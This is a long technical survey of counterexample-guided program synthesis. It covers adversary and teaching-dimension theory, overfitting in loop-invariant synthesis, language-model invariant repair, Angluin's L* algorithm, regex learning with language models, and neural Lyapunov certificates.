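In the 334,455 example, the adversary returned the smallest failing input each time. The largest, 334,454, would have led the learner directly to the right constant. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) studied whether the kind of counterexample also affects what the loop can learn at all when the class of programs is infinite.

Unlike ordinary machine learning, formal synthesis demands exact answers and has control over the adversary. Another difference, which Jha and Seshia point out, is that machine learning traditionally studies specialised classes, such as linear functions or decision trees, with an algorithm designed for each, while synthesis searches general programs with general-purpose solvers. They therefore use a very general model that treats a program as the set of behaviours it allows and numbers each behaviour. The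 learner receives a stream of correct behaviours and also counterexamples, which are behaviours that the candidate allows and the target does not. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the target, even if it cannot tell that it has.

In this model, a learner that always receives the smallest counterexample can't learn anything it couldn't learn from arbitrary counterexamples. Suppose the target is the square of integer points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the candidates are all rectangles. If the learner starts with the whole plane, the counterexamples nearest the centre are (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which fix the four sides. A less helpful adversary might return (500, 3), but the learner can then propose single points, working outwards from the centre, and the first one the adversary rejects is the smallest counterexample. This may take many more queries, but the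 theorem covers only what the loop can eventually learn, not how fast.

A "history-bounded" adversary returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far. It resembles the practice of testing a system only for as long as its known good runs last. This can make learning impossible. Suppose the target is either the set of all natural numbers or the numbers from 0 to some limit. With an ordinary adversary, the learner proposes all the numbers. A counterexample shows that there is a limit, and from then on the learner proposes everything up to the largest number seen. The history-bounded adversary never returns anything, because every wrong number is larger than every right one, and the correct examples alone never show whether a larger one is still to come. (Jha and Seshia's own example uses only the sets with a limit, but a learner could identify those without any counterexamples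 by tracking the largest number seen.)

Jha and Seshia argue that the same restriction can help a learner with limited memory, which keeps its current candidate but not past examples. The adversary's answers depend on those examples, so the learner can use the answers to recover information about them. The learner proposes a number that is certain to be wrong, and if the adversary rejects it, a larger correct example must already have appeared. By trying larger and larger wrong numbers, the learner finds out how far the examples reached and can then test the numbers below that point. This advantage seems narrow and fragile, since a learner that kept just the largest example could do the same with an ordinary adversary. With unlimited memory, the advantage disappears and the ordinary adversary is strictly more powerful.

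### Teaching dimension

For a finite class the loop is certain to stop, and what remains is how soon. For each target c in a class C, take the smallest set of labelled examples that rules out every other candidate. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the target that needs the most:

$$TD(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{T\ \text{identifies}\ c}|T|$$

Jha and Seshia prove that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples a loop needs if the examples have to identify any target in the class. A lucky guess can still end the loop sooner, because the adversary will confirm it. The teaching dimension can be as large as the number of candidates minus one. It reaches this maximum when the class consists of the correct program and copies of it that are each wrong on a different input.

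A low teaching dimension doesn't guarantee a fast loop, though. In Angluin's class of single-string sets, one example, the string itself, is enough to identify the set, but the loop may still need 2ⁿ − 1 proposals. The teaching dimension assumes a teacher who picks the most useful examples, while an adversary can return any counterexample.

Each input rules out some of the wrong candidates, and finding the fewest inputs that together rule out all of them is the minimum set cover problem. This problem is NP-hard, so it is reasonable for a practical adversary to return the first counterexample it finds.

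### Replacing the solvers

CEGIS grew out of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method for checking existing systems. In that method, a tool checks a simplified model of a system and refines the model whenever the check reports a failure that cannot occur in the real system. The 2006 paper called its loop "counterexample-driven". *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) used the name CEGIS and extended the method to concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time and can interfere with each other. For these programs, the search for counterexamples used a model checker that explores the possible states one by one instead of a SAT solver, which let the loop handle larger problems.

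The learner can also be replaced. Hybrids of language models and solvers, already in use, "add a learned proposer to the loop", according to the 2026 University of Washington course. As with the neural network learner that Polgreen and colleagues used, a solver can still check every program before the loop returns it, but the loop may never stop. Unlike a SAT solver, a language model also cannot establish that no candidate fits, so after a run of bad proposals the programmer can't tell whether the task is impossible or the model is just not finding the answer.

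### What the guarantee covers

Sketch's guarantee covers every possible input for programs that manipulate the bits of fixed-size words, but only inputs up to a bound for programs that use integers or data structures. Solar-Lezama checked most of the integer benchmarks on values from 0 to 8. The resulting programs were also correct beyond that range, but confirming this required examining them by hand. The answer "no candidate fits" applies only to the range of constants that Sketch has tried, so Sketch starts with a small range and enlarges it when the search fails.

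The same gap appears in Scythe, a more recent tool that fills holes in distributed protocols, the rules by which networked computers coordinate. In *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching*, Egolf, Schultz and Tripakis (2024) had Scythe check each candidate on one finite instance of the protocol, with a fixed set of computers, then separately proved that the finished protocols work for any number of computers. They attribute this to the notation, in which an expression filling a hole can refer to the set of all computers but cannot name a particular one. The learner therefore cannot write a special case for the computers in the instance it is checked on.

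Sketch will reproduce any mistake in the reference program it checks against, and it ignores anything the comparison leaves out. A hash table, for example, returns the right answers with any hash function, even one that makes the table very slow by putting every item in the same bucket. Sketch would accept that function because the outputs match.

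## Finding loop invariants, where the loop itself overfits

Sketch only accepts loops that stop within a fixed number of steps. To prove something about a loop that may run any number of times, a verifier needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and still holds after every pass. CEGIS suits this task because the learner can propose a condition and a solver can look for a program state (a value for each variable) that rules out the condition. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, used such problems to measure how much CEGIS overfits to its own counterexamples.

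One of their problems, fib_19, is this short program:

```
assume 0 ≤ m ≤ n
x = 0;  y = m
while x < n:
    x = x + 1
    if x > m:  y = y + 1
assert y = n
```

With m = 2 and n = 4, the pair (x, y) goes through (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). So y stays at m until x catches up, and then they rise together. Running the program checks the assertion for one choice of m and n at a time. An invariant I proves it for all of them if it meets three conditions, where x′ and y′ are the values after one more pass:

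$$\begin{aligned}
\text{start:}\quad & 0\le m\le n,\ x=0,\ y=m\ \Rightarrow\ I(m,n,x,y)\\
\text{step:}\quad & I(m,n,x,y),\ x<n\ \Rightarrow\ I(m,n,x',y')\\
\text{exit:}\quad & I(m,n,x,y),\ x\ge n\ \Rightarrow\ y=n
\end{aligned}$$

The step condition causes most of the trouble. Take the candidate x ≤ y ≤ n. It is true at every moment of every run, and it meets the exit condition, because x ≥ n leaves no room for y to be anything but n. But it also allows the state m = 0, n = 4, x = 1, y = 4, and one pass from there gives y = 5, which is larger than n. No real run reaches that state (with m = 0, x and y are always equal). The proof fails anyway, because the step condition covers every state the candidate allows. The candidate has to be stricter, for example:

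$$x\le y\le n\ \wedge\ \bigl(y=m\ \vee\ (x\ge m\wedge x\ge y)\bigr)$$

This amounts to saying that y is the larger of x and m, and is at most n. It meets all three conditions.

### Richer grammars, more failures

The learner builds its candidates from a grammar, a list of the operations it may use. A poor grammar may not contain any correct invariant, so it seems safer to supply a rich one. Padhi and colleagues tested this on five synthesis tools, including a descendant of Sketch, with 180 invariant problems and a limit of 30 minutes per run. They ran every problem with six grammars, each containing the one before it. LoopInvGen, the tool they examined most closely, did this on fib_19:

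| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = | no answer | |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | addition, subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | division, remainder | 88 | 68.0 s |

With both Polyhedra and Peano, LoopInvGen found the invariant given above. It contains only comparisons, so Intervals was already expressive enough, and the grammars below it in the table only added expressions the invariant didn't need.

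Along the way, the learner used the extra operations to fit the counterexamples it had. One condition it generated with the Peano grammar contains the clause (m − n)(x − y) = 1. Two whole numbers multiply to 1 only if both are 1 or both are −1. Because m is never larger than n, both must be −1 here, so the clause holds only when m is one less than n and x is one less than y. Like "if x = −5 then 5", it covers only a special case. Padhi and colleagues call a candidate spurious if it fits all the examples so far but violates the specification.

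All five tools failed on some problems that they could solve with a less expressive grammar. The solver CVC4 failed on 21 such problems when the grammar gained multiplication by a constant, and LoopInvGen failed on ten when the grammar allowed variables to be multiplied together.

A richer grammar can slow LoopInvGen down even without overfitting, because each round has more candidates to search. Padhi and colleagues separated the two effects by counting rounds in pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. The run with the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. Of these slower runs, 67% took the same number of rounds as the run with the simpler grammar, which suggests that the larger search slowed them down. Another 27% took more rounds, a sign of overfitting, and 6% took fewer.

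So overfitting is real here, but by this count it is the smaller of the two problems. Even fib_19, the example chosen to show overfitting, fits this pattern. From Intervals to Peano, the number of rounds grew 4.6-fold and the total time more than 200-fold, so the average round took about 46 times as long. The count leaves out failed runs, since nobody knows how many rounds they would have needed, and overfitting could well be more common among them.

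### Counting spurious candidates

Padhi and colleagues define the "potential for overfitting" as the number of spurious candidates. For a problem S with grammar E and a set Z of correct examples, it is

$$\Omega(S,Z)=\bigl|\{e\in E:\ e\text{ fits every example in }Z\text{ but does not solve }S\}\bigr|$$

Suppose there are three possible inputs and two possible outputs, which makes 2³ = 8 functions, and the grammar can express each in exactly one way. After one example, four functions fit. One is correct and the other three are spurious, so Ω = 3. If the grammar contains only the two constant functions, one example leaves a single candidate. Ω is then 0 if the target is constant; otherwise, the grammar doesn't contain the target. Adding expressions to a grammar can never lower Ω, because every spurious candidate in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one.

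Their main theorem is a "no-free-lunch" result, the name machine learning uses for proofs that no learner is good at everything. Let X be the set of inputs, Y the set of outputs, both finite, and m a number of counterexamples smaller than |X|. Suppose the grammar can express more than

$$t=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\frac{|X|!\;|Y|^i}{(|X|-i)!}$$

different functions. Then for every learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve with m counterexamples, although some other learner could.

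The proof is a counting argument. The fraction |X|!/(|X| − i)! is the number of ways to pick i different inputs in order, and |Y|^i is the number of ways to assign outputs to them, so t is the number of possible histories with at most m counterexamples. A deterministic learner proposes one candidate after each history, so it can propose at most t different functions, however the adversary behaves. A grammar with more than t functions must therefore contain some function f that the learner never proposes after any of these histories. If the specification is "agree with f on every input", the grammar contains a solution, but this learner won't reach it within m counterexamples. A different learner that always proposes f first would solve the same problem without any counterexamples.

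In the example with m = 1, t is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, and there are eight functions, so every learner misses at least one.

The theorem assumes that the learner and adversary are deterministic (Padhi and colleagues expect a randomised version to hold too) and that specifications can use equality, which the proof needs to express "agree with f". It also depends on what it means to solve a problem with m examples. In machine learning, the learner usually has to succeed on an arbitrary set of m random examples, which would be far too strict here because synthesis allows no errors. Padhi and colleagues require only that some adversary can lead the learner to a solution within m examples. This standard is much easier to meet, which makes the theorem stronger, because the failure it proves holds even with the most helpful choice of counterexamples.

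It is less clear how much this explains about the experiments, because the theorem measures a grammar by how many functions it can express, and that number doesn't distinguish the six grammars. Over a finite range of integers, even Equalities can express every possible condition by listing the allowed states one at a time. Padhi and colleagues give a second version of the theorem for unbounded integers, but it requires a grammar with uncountably many functions, and there are only countably many finite expressions over a countable vocabulary. Intervals and Peano differ in how many spurious candidates are short enough for the learner to reach before the right one, so the order of the search probably matters more than the size of the grammar.

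### Two remedies

Both remedies that Padhi and colleagues propose use that ordering of grammars. The simpler one, PLearn, runs several copies of a tool at once, each with a different grammar, and takes the first answer. For a problem posed with Polyhedra, it runs four copies, from Equalities up to Polyhedra. Any answer is valid for the original problem because the larger grammar contains the smaller ones. All five tools failed less often with PLearn, and failures tended to fall as the grammar grew richer, whereas without PLearn they had started to rise.

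Running six copies takes a lot of computing power, however, and some of the tools already run many threads. Hybrid enumeration gets nearly the same effect in a single thread. Like many synthesisers, it builds expressions in order of size, but it also decides when to move on to a richer grammar. For each combination of grammar and size, it estimates the number of expressions as the number of building blocks raised to the power of the size, and it tries the combinations with the fewest expressions first. A grammar with 10 building blocks has roughly 10⁴ = 10,000 expressions of size four, and one with 20 has roughly 20³ = 8,000 of size three, so the method tries the shorter expressions from the richer grammar first. It stores each expression to reuse in larger ones and never builds the same one twice.

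Like regularisation, this favours simple candidates, but it delays complicated ones rather than excluding them. If a solution exists within the size limit, the method will eventually reach it.

Adding hybrid enumeration to LoopInvGen kept the median running time within 4% of the original at every level, while PLearn with the Peano grammar used about five and a half times as much total computing. On the invariant problems from a 2018 synthesis competition, the modified tool solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the winning version of LoopInvGen solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. No entrant had solved the two additional problems.

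### The price of an overfitted candidate

The solver checks LoopInvGen's finished invariant against all three conditions, so none of these spurious candidates could have led to a false proof. Overfitting only slowed the search, but under a 30-minute limit, a tool that overfits badly enough returns nothing. The failure counts record these timeouts.

The same protection holds when a language model takes the learner's place. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that a wrong invariant can waste the verifier's time but can't produce a wrong verdict. Its system asks a verifier whether the proposed invariant q always holds, and whether the program's assertion holds if q is assumed. If both answers are yes, the assertion is proved. If the assertion fails even with q assumed, it is false, because assuming q can only remove runs of the program. In all other cases the system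 reports no result.

On 866 programs from a software verification competition, the verifier confirmed 710 of GPT-5.2's invariants, but far fewer were useful. With a limit of 60 seconds, they let the verifier settle 21 programs that it couldn't settle alone, and with 500 seconds only one. Wei and colleagues read 50 of the cases that timed out. Only seven invariants were wrong, while 19 repeated the program's own assertion, as "y = n" would for fib_19. Repeating the assertion leaves the verifier with the original problem, but it isn't overfitting, since the model had seen no counterexamples to overfit to.

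### Language models that patch one state at a time

A language model that receives counterexamples can still overfit to them. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, asked two models from 2024 to repair failed invariants. GPT-4o repaired 6% of 420 failed invariants when told which condition had failed, and 16% when also given the values that broke it. In one case, the invariant failed at n = −1. The model's repair handled −1 but failed at −2, the next repair handled −2 but failed elsewhere, and after a few more attempts the model proposed its first invariant again.

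Unlike a CEGIS learner, the model did not have to fit every earlier counterexample. The prompt contained only one failed invariant and one set of values. So the loop is partly at fault. Newer models may also be better at this.

*ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for Rust programs that guards against patches ruling out only a single state. The system collects up to ten counterexamples for each failure and uses the verifier to check that counterexamples to invariants are genuine. A language model then judges whether a real run could reach these states. If it could, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing; otherwise it is too weak and needs strengthening, as with x ≤ y ≤ n in fib_19. The model writes several repairs, and the system keeps the one that rules out the most counterexamples.

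Extra counterexamples helped only a little. On 187 proofs with one faulty invariant each, the system repaired 106 with ten counterexamples and 100 with one. The checking and ranking seem to matter more. On 68 harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 29.4%, whether it got only the verifier's error messages or got unchecked counterexamples and had to make the repair directly. The full system succeeded on 41.2%.

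It may be more useful to tell the model where its reasoning went wrong. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the model has to argue, step by step, that its failed invariant works. A second call to the model translates the steps into logical formulas, and a solver checks each one. In their example, a loop counter j goes up to m, and the model had reasoned that j must equal m + 1 once j > m. That doesn't follow, because the invariant allowed j to be larger. When the model was told this, it added j ≤ m + 1 and the proof went through. When it was told only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, it had substituted the assertion itself, which fails the step condition.

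With GPT-4.1, this method solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs. Two tools that return counterexamples to the model, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409. The tools differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to the feedback alone, and the winning method used considerably more text per solution. The result still makes sense, because a counterexample rules out one state without showing what else is wrong, while a faulty step such as "j > m, so j = m + 1" covers every state with that fault.

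### Learning from failures in advance

A model can also learn from failed invariants during training, outside the loop. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) took verified programs in the language Dafny and broke their invariants, for example by changing "index ≤ length" to "index < length", which fails on an empty list. They trained small language models to recover the correct invariant from the broken one and the verifier's error message. They also included examples with the invariant deleted. On 472 test programs, this training raised the share that Google's Gemma-4-E4B got right on its first attempt from 8.1% to 50.8%.

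The broken invariants account for only part of the improvement. Training on the deleted invariants alone already brought the model to 44.3%, and the best result also needed a larger set of trainable weights. The quality of the correct answers also matters. Wei and colleagues had trained a small model on invariants taken directly from a verifier's output, and the number it got right rose only from 419 to 431. In *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026) simplified and rewrote such invariants before training on them, which nearly doubled the share of correct invariants that two small Qwen3 models produced.

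The loop added little once the models were trained. With up to five attempts per method and the verifier's errors after each, untrained Gemma went from 8.1% to 16.5%. The best trained version went from 50.8% to 53.6%, and a trained Qwen model from 53.6% to 54.4%. The trained models gained less partly because they had already solved the easier programs. King and Koutavas also point out that each training example contained a single repair, so the models never practised making progress over several rounds.

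## Learning regular expressions from a teacher

Regular expressions are a cleaner test than loop invariants. A loop invariant can take many correct forms, which makes it hard to say how far a failed candidate was from a right answer. A regular expression is a pattern that matches some strings and rejects the rest. For example, `a*b` matches any number of a's followed by one b. Each pattern corresponds to a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a string and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. A program can check whether two patterns are equivalent, meaning that they match exactly the same strings.

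In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and the teacher, acting as the usual adversary, either confirms it or returns a counterexample. In a membership query, the learner chooses a string itself and asks whether the unknown automaton accepts it.

### Three states from one counterexample

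Suppose the unknown set consists of every string of a's and b's in which an a comes directly before a b. L* keeps a table with a row for each beginning it has tried and a column for each ending. An entry is 1 if the beginning followed by the ending is in the set, and 0 otherwise. If two beginnings have different rows, they must lead to different states, because adding the same ending to both can produce one string that is in the set and one that isn't.

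The learner starts with the empty string, ε, as its only beginning and only ending. It asks about ε and the one-letter extensions, a and b, to find out where each letter leads. None of these strings is in the set, so all the rows are the same and the first guess has a single state that rejects every string. The teacher returns ab as a counterexample.

L* adds ab and its prefix a to the beginnings and asks about their extensions. Now there is a conflict. The rows for ε and a both contain just a 0, which would put them in the same state, but adding a b to each gives b, which is outside the set, and ab, which is in it. L* therefore adds b as a second ending:

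| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 1 | 1 |
| b (extension) | 0 | 0 |
| aa (extension) | 0 | 1 |
| aba (extension) | 1 | 1 |
| abb (extension) | 1 | 1 |

There are three different rows, so the next guess has three states. The extensions' rows determine the moves between them. For example, b has the same row as ε, so reading b in the start state leaves the automaton in that state. If an extension's row matched no beginning's row, L* would make that extension a beginning too, adding a state. The teacher confirms the three-state guess after two equivalence queries and 11 membership queries.

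The counterexample showed only that ab belongs to the set, so a learner could have proposed a set containing only ab. L* didn't, because its further queries showed that aba and abb also belong.

### Why there are never more guesses than states

Reid and Cao (2023) give a short proof in *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton* that L* needs at most n equivalence queries when the smallest correct automaton has n states. Each guess is the only automaton of its size that fits the table, and no smaller one fits. After a counterexample, the new guess still fits the old entries but differs from the old guess, so it must have more states. It can't have more than n, because two beginnings that lead to the same state of the correct automaton always have the same row. Since the first guess has at least one state, there can be at most n − 1 wrong guesses before the correct one.

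The number of membership queries also depends on the length of the counterexamples. With k letters in the alphabet and counterexamples of at most m letters, the table has at most

$$(k+1)\,\bigl(n+m(n-1)\bigr)\,n$$

entries. That is 63 for the example above, many of which would repeat the same string.

A long counterexample creates a lot of work for L* because L* adds all its prefixes. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, lecture notes from Oxford, describes a version that looks for the one useful prefix. It replaces the first part of the counterexample with the stored beginning for the state that the guess reaches after reading that part, then uses a query to check whether the resulting string is in the set. The answer is right for the original string when nothing is replaced and wrong when everything is, so it must change somewhere in between. At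 that point the guess has merged two states that should be separate. Binary search finds the point with about ten queries for a counterexample of 1,000 letters.

This version can receive the same counterexample twice. In the notes' example, a string belongs to the set if its number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first guess rejects every string, and the teacher returns bbb. The second guess has an extra state but still rejects every string, so the teacher returns bbb again. The loop still makes progress, because its guarantee comes from the growing number of states and not from classifying every stored string correctly.

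The counterexamples are essential. If the secret string in one of Angluin's single-string sets consists of 32 zeros and ones, the set's smallest automaton has 34 states. L* first guesses that the set is empty. The only possible counterexample is the secret string, so L* needs at most 33 more guesses. If the teacher answered only yes or no, a learner might again need 2³² − 1 queries, even if it could also make membership queries.

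### Small automata and incomplete teachers

L* is biased toward simple answers because it always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its table. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) implement L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and prove that the result is never larger than the smallest correct automaton, even if the teacher sometimes misses a counterexample. To prove that the result is also correct, they have to assume that the teacher confirms only correct guesses.

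So L* cannot end up with an automaton full of special cases. If the teacher stops too soon, the result has too few states.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig ran their program with a teacher that tests each guess on 500 random ten-letter words. The target was the set of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The teacher found two counterexamples, bb and bab, and L* learned the correct four-state automaton. If the target were the 32-letter secret string, the same teacher would never find a counterexample, because all its test words are too short. L* would then wrongly return a one-state automaton, the smallest possible, that rejects every string.

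### A language model as the learner

A June 2026 study used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the learner. The model received strings labelled as matching or not matching and had to write the regular expression used to label them. Unlike L*, it couldn't choose which strings to have labelled.

The teacher knew the target expression and drew its counterexamples from the strings that either the guess or the target matched, but not both. For regular expressions, there is an automaton that accepts exactly these strings. If it accepts nothing, the guess is correct, so such a teacher can be a sound verifier.

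The teacher could return up to 250 counterexamples per round, but a long list of similar strings is not much use to the learner. The researchers therefore clustered them, replacing some individual strings with patterns that cover several. Suppose the target is again "an a directly before a b" and the guess is "starts with ab". The guess is wrong on aab and bab. Clustering could replace both with `[ab]ab` to show that the first letter doesn't matter, since `[ab]` means "either a or b".

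The full system added a reflection step and a repair loop. In the reflection step, the model received a prompt containing its previous expression, the reasoning behind it and the new counterexamples, and had to explain what had gone wrong before trying again. The repair loop gave the model up to three attempts within each round. After each attempt, a program checked whether the expression was valid, fitted all the stored examples and was equivalent to the target. Any errors went into the next prompt, and the system kept the best attempt.

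The researchers tested two sets of expressions. The simple set used three letters and three operations: joining, choice and the star, which means "repeat any number of times". The extended set came from an existing collection and added operations such as negation and counted repetition. They grouped the expressions by how deeply their stars were nested, so `a*b` has depth 1 and `(a*b)*` has depth 2.

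For comparison, the model also worked from random labelled strings, starting with three and going up to 3,000 before the researchers counted the run as a failure. The loop started with at most eight examples and could collect about 2,750 more over its 12 rounds, so the two methods had similar limits. These are the shares of runs that found a correct expression:

| Expressions | Random examples | Clustered counterexamples | With reflection and repair |
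|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

All three methods solved every expression without stars. On the deepest simple expressions, the method using random examples succeeded in 2 of 63 runs and the full system in 24.

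These are big improvements, but L* would have done better. The smallest automata for these expressions have between three and nine states, so L* would need at most nine equivalence queries for any of them and would never fail. L* has the advantage of membership queries, though, and it returns an automaton that someone would still have to convert into an expression. The study is better evidence about how language models use feedback than about how to learn regular expressions. The language model's success depended more on how deeply the stars were nested than on the number of states, which determines the bound for L*.

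### What produced the gain

Switching from random examples to clustered counterexamples accounts for about 60% of the improvement on the deepest simple expressions and about 85% of it on the deepest extended ones. Reflection and repair account for the rest.

In the full system, replacing ordinary counterexamples with clusters raised the success rate from 47.6% to 85.7% on simple expressions of depth 2, from 52.4% to 76.2% on those of depth 3, and from 61.1% to 77.8% on extended expressions of depth 2. The model apparently learns more from seeing the overall pattern of its error than from many strings that illustrate the same part of it.

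The repair loop helped on simple expressions. Without it, success at depth 3 fell from 76.2% to 66.7%. The loop allows up to three guesses per round, but seeing the errors between attempts seems to matter beyond the extra guesses. When the researchers had the model write ten expressions at once and kept the best, it did no better than with one.

The evidence that reflection helps is weak. Removing it made no difference on simple expressions of depth 3, and success on extended expressions of depth 2 rose from 77.8% to 88.9% without it. Each comparison used about 20 expressions, with one run per expression, so a difference of one or two expressions means little.

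Some failures came from missing instructions in the prompt rather than from difficulty learning the pattern. In a version of the loop without clusters or repair, the model solved 14.3% of simple expressions at depth 1 with a bare prompt and 71.4% when the prompt also described the required syntax and answer format.

The researchers counted the total tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, used by each method. At most depths, clustered counterexamples without reflection or repair gave more correct answers than random examples and used fewer tokens. The full system, which includes both steps, usually succeeded most often but used more tokens than the version without them.

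The counterexamples helped a stronger model less. With random examples, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 75.0% of the simple expressions at depth 3, about the same share as gpt-oss-120b solved with the full system. The full system raised GPT-5.4's share to 85.7%. At depth 4, GPT-5.4 solved 85.7%, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b with the full system.

### Are counterexamples and simplicity rivals?

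The researchers noticed that the model tended to overfit in the early rounds. With only a few examples, it wrote long expressions that described those examples and little else. They regularised it through the prompt, telling it to prefer simpler, more general expressions. The instructions also limited expressions to 60 characters and a star depth of 4 for the simple set, and to 150 characters and a star depth of 2 for the extended set.

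Taking these instructions out of the full system made almost no difference:

| Expressions | With simplicity instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Simple, depth 2 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 77.8% | 83.3% |

Each of the three gaps amounts to a single expression, and one of them goes the wrong way.

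The researchers think the counterexamples serve the same purpose. An expression that lists special cases has to grow with every batch of counterexamples, and a general pattern soon becomes easier to write. This explanation is plausible and fits what they saw in the transcripts, but they didn't measure it separately.

The experiment can't show that asking for simplicity is useless, because it never removed that request completely. Even without the extra instructions, the prompt included a request for "a concise regex" and an instruction to "prefer compact factorizations". The comparison therefore shows only what explicit limits add to a milder request. Those limits also relied on information that someone learning an unknown expression wouldn't have, since the maximum star depths exactly matched the depths of the hardest expressions in each set.

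The results show that simplicity instructions could not replace the counterexamples. The runs with random examples had the same instructions and still succeeded only 3.2% of the time on the deepest simple expressions. The researchers didn't test random examples without the instructions, so we don't know how much the instructions helped those runs.

A preference for simplicity is compatible with the teacher's checks, but it adds very little in this loop. The teacher accepts only a correct expression, so the preference's only possible benefit is to help the model find one within 12 rounds. The same preference matters much more in L*, because the bound on the number of guesses depends on always proposing the smallest automaton that fits the data.

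Simplicity should matter more when the adversary can't look beyond the training examples. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) studies a task of this kind. A language model receives several small "worlds" of objects with properties and relations. Some objects are labelled, and the model must write one logical formula that picks out the labelled objects in every world. A program checks the formula on every object, repairs it where it can, and passes the best version and its remaining errors back to the model. This loop beat repeated prompting in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points.

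But the program checks only the worlds the model has been shown. The models often wrote bloated formulas that treated each world as a separate case, which can pass every check without capturing the rule. After the search, Batzoglou's system shortened the successful formulas, keeping only edits that left every answer on the training worlds unchanged. The shorter formulas did slightly better overall on new worlds, although most gave the same results as before. The edits were small changes to existing formulas, so they could trim a list of special cases but were unlikely to turn it into the right rule.

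## Neural networks that certify a controller is stable

The teacher in the last section could compare two regular expressions exactly, because each has finitely many states. A drone or a robot arm has infinitely many, one for every combination of positions, angles and speeds. Its controller is the rule that turns the current state into an action, such as the force of a motor. Engineers want to know whether the controller will always bring the machine back to rest, but they can't test every starting state. Loop invariants solve a similar problem for programs by letting a solver check a set of conditions instead of every possible run. Lyapunov functions do the same in control theory, and a neural network can learn one in a counterexample-guided loop.

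### A quantity that falls along every path

A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. A Lyapunov function V generalises this idea by giving each state of a system a number that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can take. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares V to stored energy and to the functions computer scientists use to prove that a program halts, which decrease at every step and have a minimum.

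Take a system with one variable and the equation dx/dt = −x, so that x always moves towards 0. Along a path, V changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\frac{dV}{dx}\cdot\frac{dx}{dt}$$

The candidate V = x fails because it is negative when x is negative. It is also rising at x = −1, at a rate of 1. The candidate V = x² is positive everywhere except at 0, and its rate of change, 2x · (−x) = −2x², is negative everywhere except at 0. This proves, without solving the equation, that every path approaches 0.

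A barrier certificate uses the same kind of calculation to prove that a system never enters a dangerous state. It is a function h that is positive or zero on a safe set and can't fall below zero along any path that starts there. For dx/dt = −x, the function h = 1 − x² shows that a path starting between −1 and 1 stays there, because h rises at a rate of 2x². A barrier certificate resembles a loop invariant, but it applies to continuous motion instead of passes through a loop. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes a loop that trains networks to be barrier certificates.

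### Training on states, checking the whole region

With two variables, finding V is already harder. Consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-y$$

Every path of this system converges to (0, 0), but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane. The obvious candidate, x² + y², fails at (3, 2), where it increases at a rate of 10.

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, looked for a function that works inside a circle of radius 100. Their network had two hidden neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of x and y:

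$$V=(w_1x+w_2y)^2+(w_3x+w_4y)^2$$

The learner starts from randomly sampled states and adjusts the weights until V is positive and falling at all of them. The solver Z3 then holds the weights fixed and searches the whole disc for a state where V is not positive or not falling. Any such state joins the training set. Z3 found two counterexamples before proving the third candidate correct.

One function that works is V = x² + 2,500y². Its rate of change is

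$$\frac{dV}{dt}=2x^2(y-1)-5{,}000\,y^2$$

Since y − 1 is at most y²/4, and x² is less than 10,000 wherever y isn't zero, the first term is smaller than 5,000y² there. Where y is zero, the rate is −2x². For a circle of radius R, the same argument works with R²/4 in place of 2,500, so a larger region needs larger weights.

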